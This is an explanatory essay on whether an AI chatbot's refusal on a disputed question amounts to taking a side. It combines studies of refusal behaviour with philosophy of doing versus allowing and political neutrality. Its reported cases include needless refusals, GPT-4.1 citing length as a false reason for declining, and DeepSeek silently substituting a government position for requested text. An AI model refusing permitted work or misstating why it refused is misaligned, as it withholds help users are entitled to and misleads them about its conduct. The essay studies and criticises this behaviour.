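# Whether an AI system's refusal to answer can be morally equivalent to taking a side

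## What a refusal is and what taking a side can mean

A refusal is an output in which an AI system declines to provide some or all of what a user asked for. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude refuse to help with weapons. They have also sometimes refused to give an opinion on abortion, to argue for a particular policy or to repeat an encyclopedia article about a politician. People usually regard a refusal on a disputed question as a way of staying out of the dispute.

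Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits on which the company has trained its models, including discussing controversial topics "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, a trade-press summary, quotes a stronger statement from the document in which OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's trait concerns withholding an opinion while still discussing the subject, whereas OpenAI's sentence concerns not discussing it at all. Much of the argument over refusals depends on such differences in what the system withholds and in what "taking a side" means.

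### How a refusal comes about

A chatbot's replies come from a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of writing how to produce text. Developers then influence, at up to three points, which requests it declines.

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring responses more likely, to train its models towards written traits. One trait is about not taking sides, and its description names abortion rights, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* that the principles in longer documents also shape the signals a model receives in training. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026 and presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable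 and beneficial AI*. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

Developers can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before a conversation starts. Anthropic uses one to ask for balance on political questions, and reports that it makes a substantial difference but is not foolproof. A business that builds a product on Claude (an "operator") can add its own instructions, and the constitution allows operators to have the model decline certain questions.

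The remaining option is a filter, a separate program that checks text and blocks some of it. According to the reconstruction in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), a ChatGPT user sees a reply only if the model writes one and OpenAI's filter does not flag it. Programmers who query the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek directly often get the error message "Content Exists Risk".

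The refusal rule is whatever disposition, instruction or filter determines which requests a system declines, even if nobody wrote it down or intended it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI presents its Spec as a target for training, not a description of how its models already behave. Zhang and colleagues measured part of the gap between the Spec and actual behaviour. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and twelve models behaved substantially differently on over 70,000 of them. They then had AI judges compare the answers of five OpenAI models with the Spec. The judges faulted all five models on 1.1% of random requests and on 5.1% of the requests where the five disagreed most. In the latter group, the researchers found principles that contradict one another or allow several readings. Disagreements between two Claude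 models also revealed many needless refusals.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on chance. When Dai and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a hundred times to repeat the Wikipedia article "Anti-abortion movements", it declined 75 times. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence about the rule behind it, and the stated reason may be no better. GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals. It declined to repeat the article "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" largely on that ground, yet it repeated longer articles in more than 380 recorded instances.

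### Kinds of refusal

A full refusal gives the user nothing of what they asked for, while a partial refusal gives a recognisable part of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, judge this by what the response delivers, because models sometimes say they are refusing and then comply, or say they are complying and then refuse. In an open refusal, the system states that it is declining, so the user can recognise the refusal. In a deflection, the system gives the user something else, such as a summary or a change of subject, as though that met the request. It may also weaken an answer without saying so, by leaving out passages or arguing less forcefully than it could.

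DeepSeek's replies about Taiwan show why the difference between refusing to answer and taking a side can matter. In February 2025 the chatbot refused to repeat Wikipedia's text on the island. In April, Dai and colleagues report, it responded to the request with a substitute text that described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China", the Chinese government's position. The later reply took a side outright without looking like a refusal.

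Counts of refusals also depend on how a researcher defines a refusal. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) counts a response as a refusal only when the model openly declines or merely points to official channels. Hedged replies that gave part of the requested help made up 22.0% of political answers in Chinese and 2.2% in English. When the study counted these replies as failures to help, Chinese-developed models' extra failure rate on requests about China rose from 18.4 to 32.3 percentage points.

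A balanced answer that withholds a verdict is harder to classify. Suppose a system competently sets out the arguments for and against legal abortion. It has refused nothing if the user asked for the arguments, but it has partly refused if the user asked which side is right. That refusal is open only if the system says it is withholding a verdict. Anthropic wants Claude to offer several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, but its constitution treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty.

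Refusals of dangerous requests are different because they don't claim to be neutral. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and 77% of the responses did not comply. Of these refusals, 90% were explicit. About 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% cited the developer's policy. A system that calls a request for a bomb harmful has openly judged the request, and few people would want it to stay neutral between bombers and their victims. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, also separates dangerous requests from political ones, ruling out instructions for bombs but calling for thoughtful answers, without an agenda, to politically sensitive questions.

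The border between political disputes and safety questions can move. In early September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 began declining to repeat the Wikipedia articles "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", citing dangerous procedural detail and medical instructions. Part of a political dispute had become a question of safety, at least in the wording of the refusal.

### Three cases

In case A, a system declines to say whether abortion should be legal. It gives supporters and opponents of legal abortion the same reply, and it will set out the arguments if a user wants them. Anthropic's trait describes similar conduct.

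In case B, a system declines to say who won a certified election, one whose result the responsible officials have checked and formally declared. Some supporters of the losing candidate deny the result, but the answer is on the public record and the system could give it in a sentence. This refusal would be a failure by Anthropic's stated ideals, unlike the refusal in case A, because the company asks for factual accuracy on every topic and for multiple perspectives only where consensus is missing.

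In case C, a one-sided refusal, a system writes a persuasive essay for one side of a dispute but declines to write one for the other. Few users would notice, because few ask for both essays. Anthropic looks for this with paired prompts, which request the same task from opposing political positions, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Its 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The test also penalises a milder version, in which one position gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points.

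### Four senses of taking a side

A refusal takes a side by effect when it leaves one party to the dispute better placed than that party would otherwise have been. Whether it does can depend on the baseline we choose, meaning the state of affairs we compare it with. A user who gets no answer about the election knows as much as before asking, but less than they would have known after a truthful reply.

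A refusal takes a side by message when it conveys a stance to the person who receives it, even if the words don't state one. If you ask a colleague whether the new manager is honest and the reply is "I'd rather not say", you may infer, rightly or wrongly, that your colleague has doubts. Philosophers of language call this an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without saying it and the hearer works out from the context.

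A refusal takes a side by aim when someone intends it to favour a party. The intention may be that of the developer, the operator who writes the system prompt, or a government that sets the law for both. Chinese law, for example, requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". This definition does not depend on whether an AI system can have aims of its own.

Finally, a refusal takes a side by rule when the refusal rule favours a party across the requests it covers, whatever any single refusal does. One reason to look at the rule is that, according to Anthropic, so many people send Claude similar messages that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". The company suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending each message.

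| | By effect | By message | By aim | By rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A:** no verdict on abortion law for anyone | Open to argument; depends on the baseline | Perhaps, that the question is an open one | Not in the usual case | No, if everyone gets the same reply |
| **Case B:** no answer on who won a certified election | Probably, for those who deny the result | Probably, that the result is in doubt | Not necessarily | Only if the system names the winners of comparable elections |
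| **Case C:** an essay for one side only | Slight, if the other side can easily get its essay elsewhere | Often none that a single user could detect | Not necessarily | Yes |

In Case C, the rule can be the only thing that favours a side. Suppose the imbalance is an accident of training, and the users whom the system turned away got their essays from another chatbot within a minute. The rule still favours one side, even though nobody intended this, both sides have their essays, and each user who was turned away saw an ordinary refusal.

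Case B can also be reversed. A company that fears mistakes on election night may have its chatbot decline all questions about election results. The rule treats every result alike and isn't meant to favor anyone. But if only one result is being challenged that year, a user who asks about it may well take the refusal as a hint that the result is in doubt.

Case A is the least clear of the three. People usually defend the refusal by saying that reasonable people disagree about abortion, but some people on each side deny this.

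### Moral equivalence and matched cases

A refusal might take a side in one of these senses and still be morally better or worse than taking that side openly. The two are morally equivalent if they are equally right or wrong when motive, foresight, burden and outcome are the same. In ordinary life, these are seldom the same. A company that has its chatbot endorse a party probably wants the party to win, while a company that has its chatbot decline probably wants to avoid trouble. If the endorsement seems worse, the difference in motive may fully explain why.

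The method of matched cases removes such differences by comparing two cases that are alike except that somebody does something in one and leaves something undone in the other. Suppose the chatbot's operator in case B hopes to help the losing candidate. In one version the chatbot tells users that the result is uncertain, and in the other it declines the question, with the operator knowing that users will conclude the result is uncertain. In both versions, the same number of users end up with the false belief, the operator foresees this equally well, and telling the truth would have taken one sentence. If the false statement still seems worse, that suggests the difference between doing and leaving undone matters morally in itself, as some theories of doing and allowing hold. If the two seem equally bad, declining made no moral difference, at least in this case.

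The pair is harder to build for AI systems than it looks. The operator acts in both versions, by writing an instruction, and only the chatbot's output differs. A refusal can also be an act, since it may involve sending a message. Anthropic calls refusal "the null action" and uses the term both for remaining passive and for explaining why the system will not act. An error code from a filter, which Li and colleagues describe as in some ways a "maximally bare refusal", is closer to a true omission than an explanation is, so anyone building a matched pair has to specify which kind of refusal it contains.

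A single pair also proves less than it seems to, because a difference that doesn't matter when the motive is bad might matter when the motive is decent. The election pair involves a scheming operator, so it cannot by itself settle case A, where the operator may not want to favour anyone.

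## The view that declining to answer is neutral

The refusal in case A looks neutral to most people because the system seems to have done nothing. It has not argued for or against legal abortion, and the user leaves with the same opinion as before and can still consult every other source. Moral philosophers can defend this view with the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If the doctrine is right, talking users into a mistaken view of abortion is much harder to justify than leaving them with a mistaken view they already had.

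The doctrine concerns what it takes to justify conduct, which is a separate question from how bad the conduct is when unjustified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. The right to keep the police out of one's home is easier to override than the right to keep out other citizens, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Someone who thinks declining is neutral can therefore admit that a few refusals are as bad as open partisanship. They have to show that ordinary reasons, such as doubt about the right answer, can excuse declining where they would not excuse steering people.

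### Starting a sequence or letting one run

Philippa Foot began the modern debate in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which describes two ways of allowing something to happen. In the first, a person could stop events already under way but does not, like someone who leaves a tap leaking. In the second, which Foot called enabling, the person removes an obstacle that was holding events back, like someone who pulls out a plug.

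In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot later contrasted allowing a harmful sequence to run with starting or sustaining one. In her example, rescuers driving to save five people from the tide may leave a sixth person, in danger elsewhere, to die, but they may not reach the five by driving over a man trapped on the road, although five people live and one dies in both cases. She explained the difference by arguing that people have rights against interference and sometimes also rights to goods or services, and that interfering with someone typically requires more justification than withholding help.

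In case A, the user was uncertain before the conversation, and most of the influences that will eventually settle the question for them, such as family, religion and the news, were already present. The system could have intervened and did not. Supporters and opponents of legal abortion can both fairly demand that the system not misrepresent their arguments, but neither group has a right to its endorsement, so it can decline to give a verdict without withholding anything it owes them.

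The view that declining to answer is neutral gets less convincing as people rely more on chatbots. The survey article *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* points out that Foot's account works only if the harmful sequence is suitably independent of the person who allows it, and that the account does not explain what makes it independent. When someone reads several newspapers and asks a chatbot one question about abortion, their opinions are clearly independent of its developer. But if they have learned most of their politics from that chatbot, the developer can hardly claim to be merely watching their opinions form.

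### The most direct contribution to a harm

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a version of the doctrine based on the difference between action and inaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a person's agency as positive if their most direct contribution to a harm is an action, and negative if it is a failure to act.

The test also applies to a written refusal. The refusal's wording does not explain why the user lacks a verdict, since the user would also lack one if the screen had stayed blank. The AI's most direct contribution is not giving a verdict, so its agency is negative. If the wording has other effects, for instance because the user reads a hint into it, the AI's agency in those effects would be positive.

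Quinn also treated what an object does on a person's behalf as that person's own action. Suppose a passenger could stop a train before it hits someone on the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn held that the passenger kills, because the train is acting for him. Chatbots also act for somebody. If a company notices that its chatbot has begun to praise one political party, and leaves it running because the praise suits the company, then on Quinn's account the company is promoting that party by doing nothing to stop it. A chatbot that gives no verdicts and treats both sides alike promotes nobody on its company's behalf.

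Quinn thought this distinction rests on what belongs to a person. He argued that if others may injure you whenever they would gain more than you would lose, your body is really the community's property. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, the second half of the survey, presents the argument as covering a person's mind as well as their body, so it extends easily to political opinions. If a company may shift its users' views on abortion whenever it calculates that society would benefit, the users have lost some of their say over what they think.

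But a user who asks for a verdict has invited the influence, and the rights Quinn had in mind protect people only from what they do not want. His argument therefore counts heavily against unrequested influence, such as a remark on the morality of abortion in a reply about health insurance, but much less against an honest answer to a direct question.

The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not shown why rights against interference should be the stronger ones. In her view, he had given no more reason to prioritize them than to prioritize rights over the upper half of the body.

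### What belongs to the user

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tried to close this gap. In her examples, Bob will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital. In one, he pushes a boulder out of his way, and it rolls downhill and kills Victor. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob drives on instead of using his car to stop it. Bob does harm in the first example and merely allows it in the second.

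Woollard's explanation is that a fact about Bob's behaviour is part of the sequence leading to Victor's death only in the first case. Positive facts, such as the fact that Bob pushed the boulder, are suited to be part of such a sequence, while negative facts, such as the fact that his car was not in the way, are normally just background conditions. The exception is when a negative fact concerns something that belongs to the victim. Suppose Bob drives away a parked car that is shielding Victor. He has only withdrawn his help if the car is his own, but he has done harm if it is Victor's, because he has removed protection that belonged to Victor.

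On Woollard's account, the refusal in case A is at most a background condition of whatever the user goes on to believe, because the absence of a verdict is a negative fact and the verdict did not belong to the user. The user still has their own judgement, books and search engine. This would change if the refusal deprived users of something that belonged to them, as when an assistant that manages someone's files will not open that person's own essay on abortion. Woollard also counts a rented car as belonging to the renter during the rental, so a subscriber who has paid for answers may have a stronger complaint than someone using a free service. How strong the complaint is depends on what the subscription promised.

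Reliance alone would not change the result. Woollard imagines villagers who have lived for more than a year on the interest from someone else's bank account. If the owner withdraws the money, she says, the owner merely allows the harm that follows. By the same reasoning, when GPT-5 began declining to repeat Wikipedia's articles on abortion in 2025, OpenAI withdrew a form of help but took nothing that belonged to its users, who could still read the articles on Wikipedia. A review of her later book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), argues that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

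Woollard uses the distinction to describe two kinds of imposition. A person who does harm imposes on the victim by interfering with what belongs to them. A rule that requires someone to prevent harm imposes on that person by making their body or property available for another's use. She argues that nothing truly belongs to us unless we have some protection against both.

The refusal in case A imposes nothing on the user, so the first kind of protection is intact. The second kind fits a machine badly, because a chatbot has no belongings to protect. The computers belong to its company, and a short verdict costs the company almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar point by Frances Kamm, that reasons based on the victim's moral status apply to machines much as they apply to people, whereas reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to machines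 without subjective experience. The doctrine therefore seems to restrain a chatbot from imposing on people about as firmly as it restrains a person, but to give the chatbot less licence to do nothing.

The survey mentions a blunter objection, that when lives are at stake the doctrine is a fetish about clean hands. On this view, if you could have prevented a serious harm, it shouldn't matter how you were involved. The objection is strongest when everybody can see what the harm is, but in case A the two sides disagree about that. And if declining to support one side were the same as supporting the other, a hairdresser who doesn't talk about politics would be supporting both parties, since each could complain that her silence helped its rival.

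### The argument from restraint

The doctrine shows at most that a system may decline. A separate argument that it should decline, at least on questions like case A, is modeled on a document about universities. In February 1967 the president of the University of Chicago appointed a faculty committee, chaired by Harry Kalven Jr., to prepare a statement on the university's role in political and social action.

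The University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967) set out a "heavy presumption" against the university's taking collective action or expressing opinions on the political and social issues of the day. It described the university as "the home and sponsor of critics" but not itself the critic. The committee argued that a university cannot reach a collective position without putting pressure on members who disagree, and that it depends on their freedom to disagree. The university's silence was meant to accompany the fullest freedom for professors and students to take part in politics as individuals. The committee also thought the university should provide a forum for candid discussion of public issues.

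The committee allowed two exceptions. A university should defend itself when society threatens free inquiry. It also has to act as a body when it owns property, receives funds or awards honours, and these activities may occasionally conflict so badly with important social values that it must weigh the consequences. One member, George Stigler, wanted to narrow the second exception. He thought the university should conduct such business honourably but never use it to promote moral or political values.

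Universities still argue about institutional neutrality. Dreger (2024) defends the policy in *Institutional Neutrality and the Face of Oppression*, written for Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for a wider range of viewpoints in universities. She reports that the University of Michigan's regents had just adopted a version of it. She also quotes an opponent, Ora Pescovitz, president of Oakland University, who believes leaders can use absolute neutrality as a "crutch" to excuse their silence when their institutions ought to speak.

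The committee's main reason does not apply directly to a chatbot, which has no faculty and whose users can contradict it without risking their careers. It is also unclear which part of a university a chatbot resembles. The committee's reasoning supports silence if a chatbot is like the president's office, but supports its freedom to answer if it is like a professor whom a student approaches after class.

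Scale is probably the best reason for comparing a chatbot with the president's office rather than with a professor. A professor is one voice among hundreds, and a student who doubts her opinion can ask a colleague. A chatbot with more than a billion users can give much the same verdict in every conversation, in private, with no colleague to object. Suppose ten million people ask it about abortion in a year and its verdict changes the minds of one in fifty. That would move 200,000 people in the same direction, and if the verdict was mistaken, no opposite mistake would offset it. The Chicago committee worried that an official position would inhibit dissent, but one from a chatbot might instead persuade people, leaving fewer who disagree.

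The comparison also limits what a chatbot may decline to do. The committee held that a university should stay silent on the issue but has a duty to host the debate, and the system in case A does something similar when it sets out both sides on request. A system that refuses to discuss abortion at all is more like a university that takes no position on abortion and also cancels the debate.

### How far answers move people

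The worry about scale depends on whether a chatbot's answers change minds. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran an experiment with 2,144 people in the United States in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six economic views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

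Among participants who saw no warning about the chatbot, agreement with the mistaken view fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or about 0.84 standard deviations. About 34% of them gave it up entirely or switched to the economists' position. These are large changes for a short conversation, but they probably overstate the chatbot's influence. The researchers selected people who had agreed at least moderately with a mistaken view, and some of them would have given a milder answer the second time anyway. There was no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so it is impossible to tell how many. The researchers repeated the question straight after the conversation, so it is also unclear how long the change lasted.

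The experiment also differs from case A in that GPT-4.1 was trying to persuade people on subjects where experts largely agree. A two-sentence verdict on abortion, given once to someone who asked for it, might have much less influence. But DiGiuseppe and Robison cite earlier experiments in which chatbots changed people's voting intentions, so the influence is not confined to economics.

Their main result supports restraint for another reason. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning suggesting ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and a milder one by 23%. Because the researchers assigned the warnings at random, this comparison is sounder than the before-and-after figure. Participants who saw the strongest warning also wrote and argued more.

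It seems plausible that a chatbot known for its opinions on abortion would be less able to correct false beliefs about rent control. Dreger makes a similar claim about the local news organisation she used to run. She says its nonpartisan reporting led a conservative firefighters' union to trust it with a story. However, the experiment had people read that a chatbot was biased, so it did not test whether a chatbot loses trust by giving an opinion when asked.

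Influence of this kind would matter most directly in elections. According to *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini tend to favour certain parties when users ask whom to vote for. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current AI tools probably benefit the more vocal candidates. If so, a chatbot's recommendation can favour one candidate without anyone intending it, which is a good reason for chatbots not to make voting recommendations.

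Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a team of researchers considers it too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy. But Adam Berinsky, one of the project's leaders, says voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

Velez also made a remark that counts against the view. He said it is important to ask what the alternative is, since most voters are unlikely to spend hours in a county clerk's office researching their choices. The user in case A can still consult every other source, but may never do so.

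### Where someone owes an answer

Foot noticed that failing to act is sometimes a way of doing something. She wrote that an actor who does not turn up for a performance generally spoils it rather than allowing it to be spoiled. She also recognised that people can have a right to a service, for example because someone promised it. James Rachels had argued that a man who watches a child drown in a bath is as bad as one who pushes the child under. Foot could agree about that case, because we have a special duty of care towards children, and still distinguish between doing and allowing in other cases.

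A general-purpose chatbot does not obviously owe anyone its opinion on abortion. But suppose a county election office puts a chatbot on its website to help voters, and the chatbot declines to tell a voter when the polls close. The office cannot defend the refusal by saying that the voter is no worse off than before, because the voter came to the website for an answer the office had committed to giving.

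The defence also weakens when someone withholds help so that the harm will happen. Foot imagined people who let a beggar starve because they want his body for medical research, and she thought we would be inclined to treat this as a breach of the duty not to injure. An operator who wants to help the losing candidate, and so has a chatbot decline case B's question, is in a similar position.

### Settled facts

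The risk of error is a respectable reason for a chatbot to decline factual questions. Testers in Proof News' 2024 *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the AI models' answers as inaccurate. One answer from Meta's Llama 2 was that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows. If a voter acts on that answer, the chatbot has set off the events that lose the vote, whereas a refusal that points to the election office leaves the voter to find the correct answer. The doctrine of doing and allowing clearly favours declining when a system is unreliable.

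As AI systems become more accurate, the risk of error justifies fewer refusals. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. The trade outlet CyberScoop reports that they handle basic election facts better than in 2024 but are still not reliable enough to be a voter's main source. A system might therefore reasonably refer someone to the county for the deadline in a small local election.

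Case B is different because the system knows the answer. Woollard describes the doctrine as permitting people to allow harm when every alternative would be burdensome to them, and naming the certified winner is almost no burden. The Kalven committee's reasoning does not justify refusal either. The committee described the university's mission as the discovery, improvement and dissemination of knowledge. It asked the university to stay silent as an institution on the issues of the day, but it did not suggest that a historian should withhold an election result because the losing side disputes it.

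Declining to answer can even make a reply inaccurate. In the same 2024 test, Anthropic's Claude described allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 as "a complex political issue". Proof News classed this answer as misleading because several official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's victory. The reply endorsed neither candidate, but it presented a settled question as open. A chatbot has more reason to decline on election night, before officials have certified a result, though it can still tell the user that the count is unfinished.

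## The view that not answering favours one side

A chatbot that will not name the certified winner of an election may seem to have helped the candidate who disputes the result. People can reach that conclusion in two ways. They may accept that the chatbot only omitted something, but think omissions are no less serious than actions. Or they may think that staying out of a dispute still affects how the parties fare. These claims are independent, since someone could think omissions are as bad as actions and still think that this omission hindered nobody.

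### Whether omissions matter less

In 1973 the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but accepted that doctors may stop extraordinary treatment when death is imminent and the patient or family decides they should. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, attacked the distinction behind this policy with two cases. Smith and Jones each stand to inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones goes into the bathroom planning to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the child's head back under, but doesn't need to, and watches him drown.

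The two men have the same motive and aim, and Rachels thought neither behaved better than the other. Jones could not defend himself by saying that he only let the child die. Rachels concluded that the "bare difference" between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. He thought people believe otherwise because most killings they hear about are murders, while most cases of letting die they hear about involve humane doctors, so they mistake a difference in motive for a moral difference between killing and letting die.

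Rachels also denied that a doctor who withholds treatment does nothing. The doctor lets the patient die, and a person can do one thing by not doing another, just as he can insult someone by not shaking his hand. This point is hard to dispute, and it means that a company cannot exempt an AI system's refusal from moral judgement by calling it inaction. But it doesn't follow that the refusal must be judged as harshly as an action.

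Michael Tooley had proposed a more general principle, the symmetry principle, in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972). It concerns a process that normally leads to some outcome, an action that would start the process, and another action, needing very little effort, that would stop it before the outcome occurs. If the outcome is all that matters morally and neither action has other effects, then according to Tooley, intentionally stopping the process is morally no different from intentionally not starting it, provided the motive is the same.

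The principle applies to the different ways a chatbot can refuse. A filter that deletes a truthful reply about the election stops a process that was about to inform the user, whereas a model trained to decline never starts one. If the company wanted to keep voters ignorant in both cases, the trained refusal is as bad as the deletion.

Tooley similarly held that if a man wants someone dead, it makes no significant difference whether he shoots the person or knowingly lets a bomb kill them when he could easily warn them. In *An Irrelevant Consideration* (1980), Tooley imagined a machine with two children inside. Pressing a button kills one child, and leaving it alone kills the other. He thought the best thing to do was toss a coin, because not pressing the button is also a way of deciding which child dies.

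In *The Act Itself* (1995), Jonathan Bennett analysed the distinction between making something happen and letting it happen. He compared someone who pushes a vehicle, which rolls over a cliff, with someone who fails to put a rock in front of a vehicle that is already rolling. Most of the ways the first person could have moved would have left the vehicle safe, whereas the vehicle would still have gone over the cliff for most of the ways the second could have moved. Bennett held that the distinction consists in this difference, and he saw no reason why it should matter morally.

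Bennett's analysis can be applied to a chatbot by counting the replies it could give instead of the movements a person could make. Very few of those replies would name the election's winner, so a chatbot that declines to answer merely lets the user remain uninformed. If it instead gives one of the very few replies that would convince the user that the loser won, it makes the false belief happen. It seems odd that blame should depend on such proportions, but this may show only that Bennett badly analysed the distinction between making something happen and letting it happen. Foot, Quinn and Woollard drew the line in other places, and their reasons for caring about it don't depend on counting alternatives.

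### What one pair of cases can prove

In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan identified a weakness in this way of arguing. A factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a difference in others, because its effect on how right or wrong the conduct is may depend on the other facts of the case. Generalising from one pair to all cases is valid only if each factor adds a fixed amount regardless of those facts.

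To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a harm counts for 10 points of wrongness and a good excuse can reduce this. The excuse counts in full for people who allowed the harm but only half as much for people who did it. Smith and Jones have no excuse, so both score 10, and the distinction between doing and allowing seems to make no difference. But if two other people have an excuse that removes 80% of the wrongness when it counts in full, the one who allowed the harm scores 2 and the one who did it scores 6.

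A defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing can agree with Rachels that the two men in his bath example acted equally badly, because the doctrine is about when harm can be justified, and nothing could justify what either man did.

Rachels needs the bath example to prove more than that, because he uses it to correct people's judgement of doctors. He says a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons. Many people disagree, and the example gives them no reason to change their minds unless the distinction between killing and letting die has the same moral weight when motives are kind as when they are wicked. One of Rachels's other arguments is that withholding treatment can prolong a patient's agony when an injection would end it. Kagan's objection doesn't apply to this argument, because the argument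 concerns the outcome.

Kagan criticised the doctrine, but the warning applies equally to its defenders. They cannot take one pair of cases in which doing harm looks worse than allowing it and conclude that doing harm is always worse.

The argument that omissions matter no less than actions is therefore most convincing when the motive is bad, as with the scheming operator in the election pair. For Case A, we need a pair in which the motives are decent. Suppose there is a right answer about abortion and two companies sincerely want their users to find it. One company's chatbot gives a mistaken verdict and persuades twenty people. The other company's chatbot declines to answer, and twenty people keep the same mistaken view, though a correct verdict would have changed their minds. Many of us would probably judge the first company more harshly, even though twenty people end up mistaken in each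 case.

### The father and his two children

The claim that inaction is never neutral needs a definition of neutrality. Alan Montefiore defined it as doing one's best to help or hinder the parties to an equal degree, in a passage quoted in *Neutrality of Law Towards Religion* (Sadurski, 1990). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) reproduces his example, which is the best known. Two children each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. The father knows that whether he refuses to intervene or helps both equally, the older child, who is stronger and more resourceful, will win. If he stays neutral, he is deciding to let the older child win, which may look like "a very odd form of neutrality" to the younger one.

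*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites Iwasa's article for the claim that taking no action or position implicitly favours the stronger side, so nobody can achieve political neutrality by inaction. People often draw this lesson from examples like Montefiore's, but his example doesn't support it. By Montefiore's definition, the father is neutral because he helps neither child. Iwasa agrees that the father may be neutral, but says that he is unfair to the weaker child. Joseph Raz had used the example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to make the same point, that acting neutrally is sometimes unfair.

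If the father's silence favours the older child, so does helping both children equally, since the result is the same. He could change the result only by helping the younger child more, which most people would call taking a side.

Iwasa also writes that not helping is sometimes non-neutral, which gives Fisher and colleagues some support. But this is much weaker than their claim, and he bases it on a different example, a country that stays out of a war. Fisher and colleagues also define neutrality more broadly, as being impartial between political viewpoints. Perhaps their objection is that inaction is unfair, in which case it would be clearer to call it unfair.

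Suppose a chatbot declines to write speeches for any candidate in a local election. One candidate hires a speechwriter, while the other has only volunteers and goes without one. The chatbot has been neutral by Montefiore's definition, so a critic who calls it unfair needs a reason why its company should care whether the contest is even. A father plausibly owes his children that kind of concern, but it's less obvious that a software company owes it to candidates.

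The definition also leaves open what it means to help to an equal degree. If the chatbot wrote speeches for both candidates, both would get the same service, but the volunteers would benefit more because they had no speechwriter. Montefiore excluded such cases by assuming that equal help would not change the quarrel's result. Equal help from a chatbot might change it, so refusing both sides could hurt the weaker one more.

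Sadurski reports that Leszek Kolakowski objected to Montefiore's definition as too broad. Under that definition, a state that sells arms to both sides of a war to prolong it and weaken them both would count as neutral. He proposed that being neutral means deliberately acting so as not to influence the outcome. The father who stays out of the quarrel can also pass this test. For a chatbot, the test would favour declining to write attack adverts over writing them for everyone.

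### Uruguay and the warring states

Whether an even-handed refusal can hinder one side depends on whether withholding help counts as hindering. In an example from Raz, quoted by Iwasa, Ethiopia and Somalia are at war. Uruguay has no relations with either country but could establish them, and it could supply a commodity that is useful to both but in short supply in only one. If not helping the country with the shortage counts as hindering it, Uruguay must start supplying that country to be neutral. But on the ordinary understanding of neutrality, Uruguay would break its neutrality by starting to send one side militarily useful goods after the war had begun.

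Iwasa concludes that both helping and not helping can be non-neutral, and that neutrality is therefore "chimerical". The quoted passage seems to support a weaker conclusion. Uruguay faces the strange demand only if not helping counts as hindering. The ordinary understanding Raz appeals to implies that it doesn't, so Uruguay stays neutral by carrying on as before.

In a separate reply to Raz, which Iwasa discusses, Sadurski argued that Uruguay hinders neither country. Both went to war with rational expectations about their military resources, including which allies and suppliers they could count on. If neither was counting on Uruguay, neither is worse off than it had reason to expect. Iwasa answers that rational expectations can differ even in the same circumstances, because people start from different assumptions.

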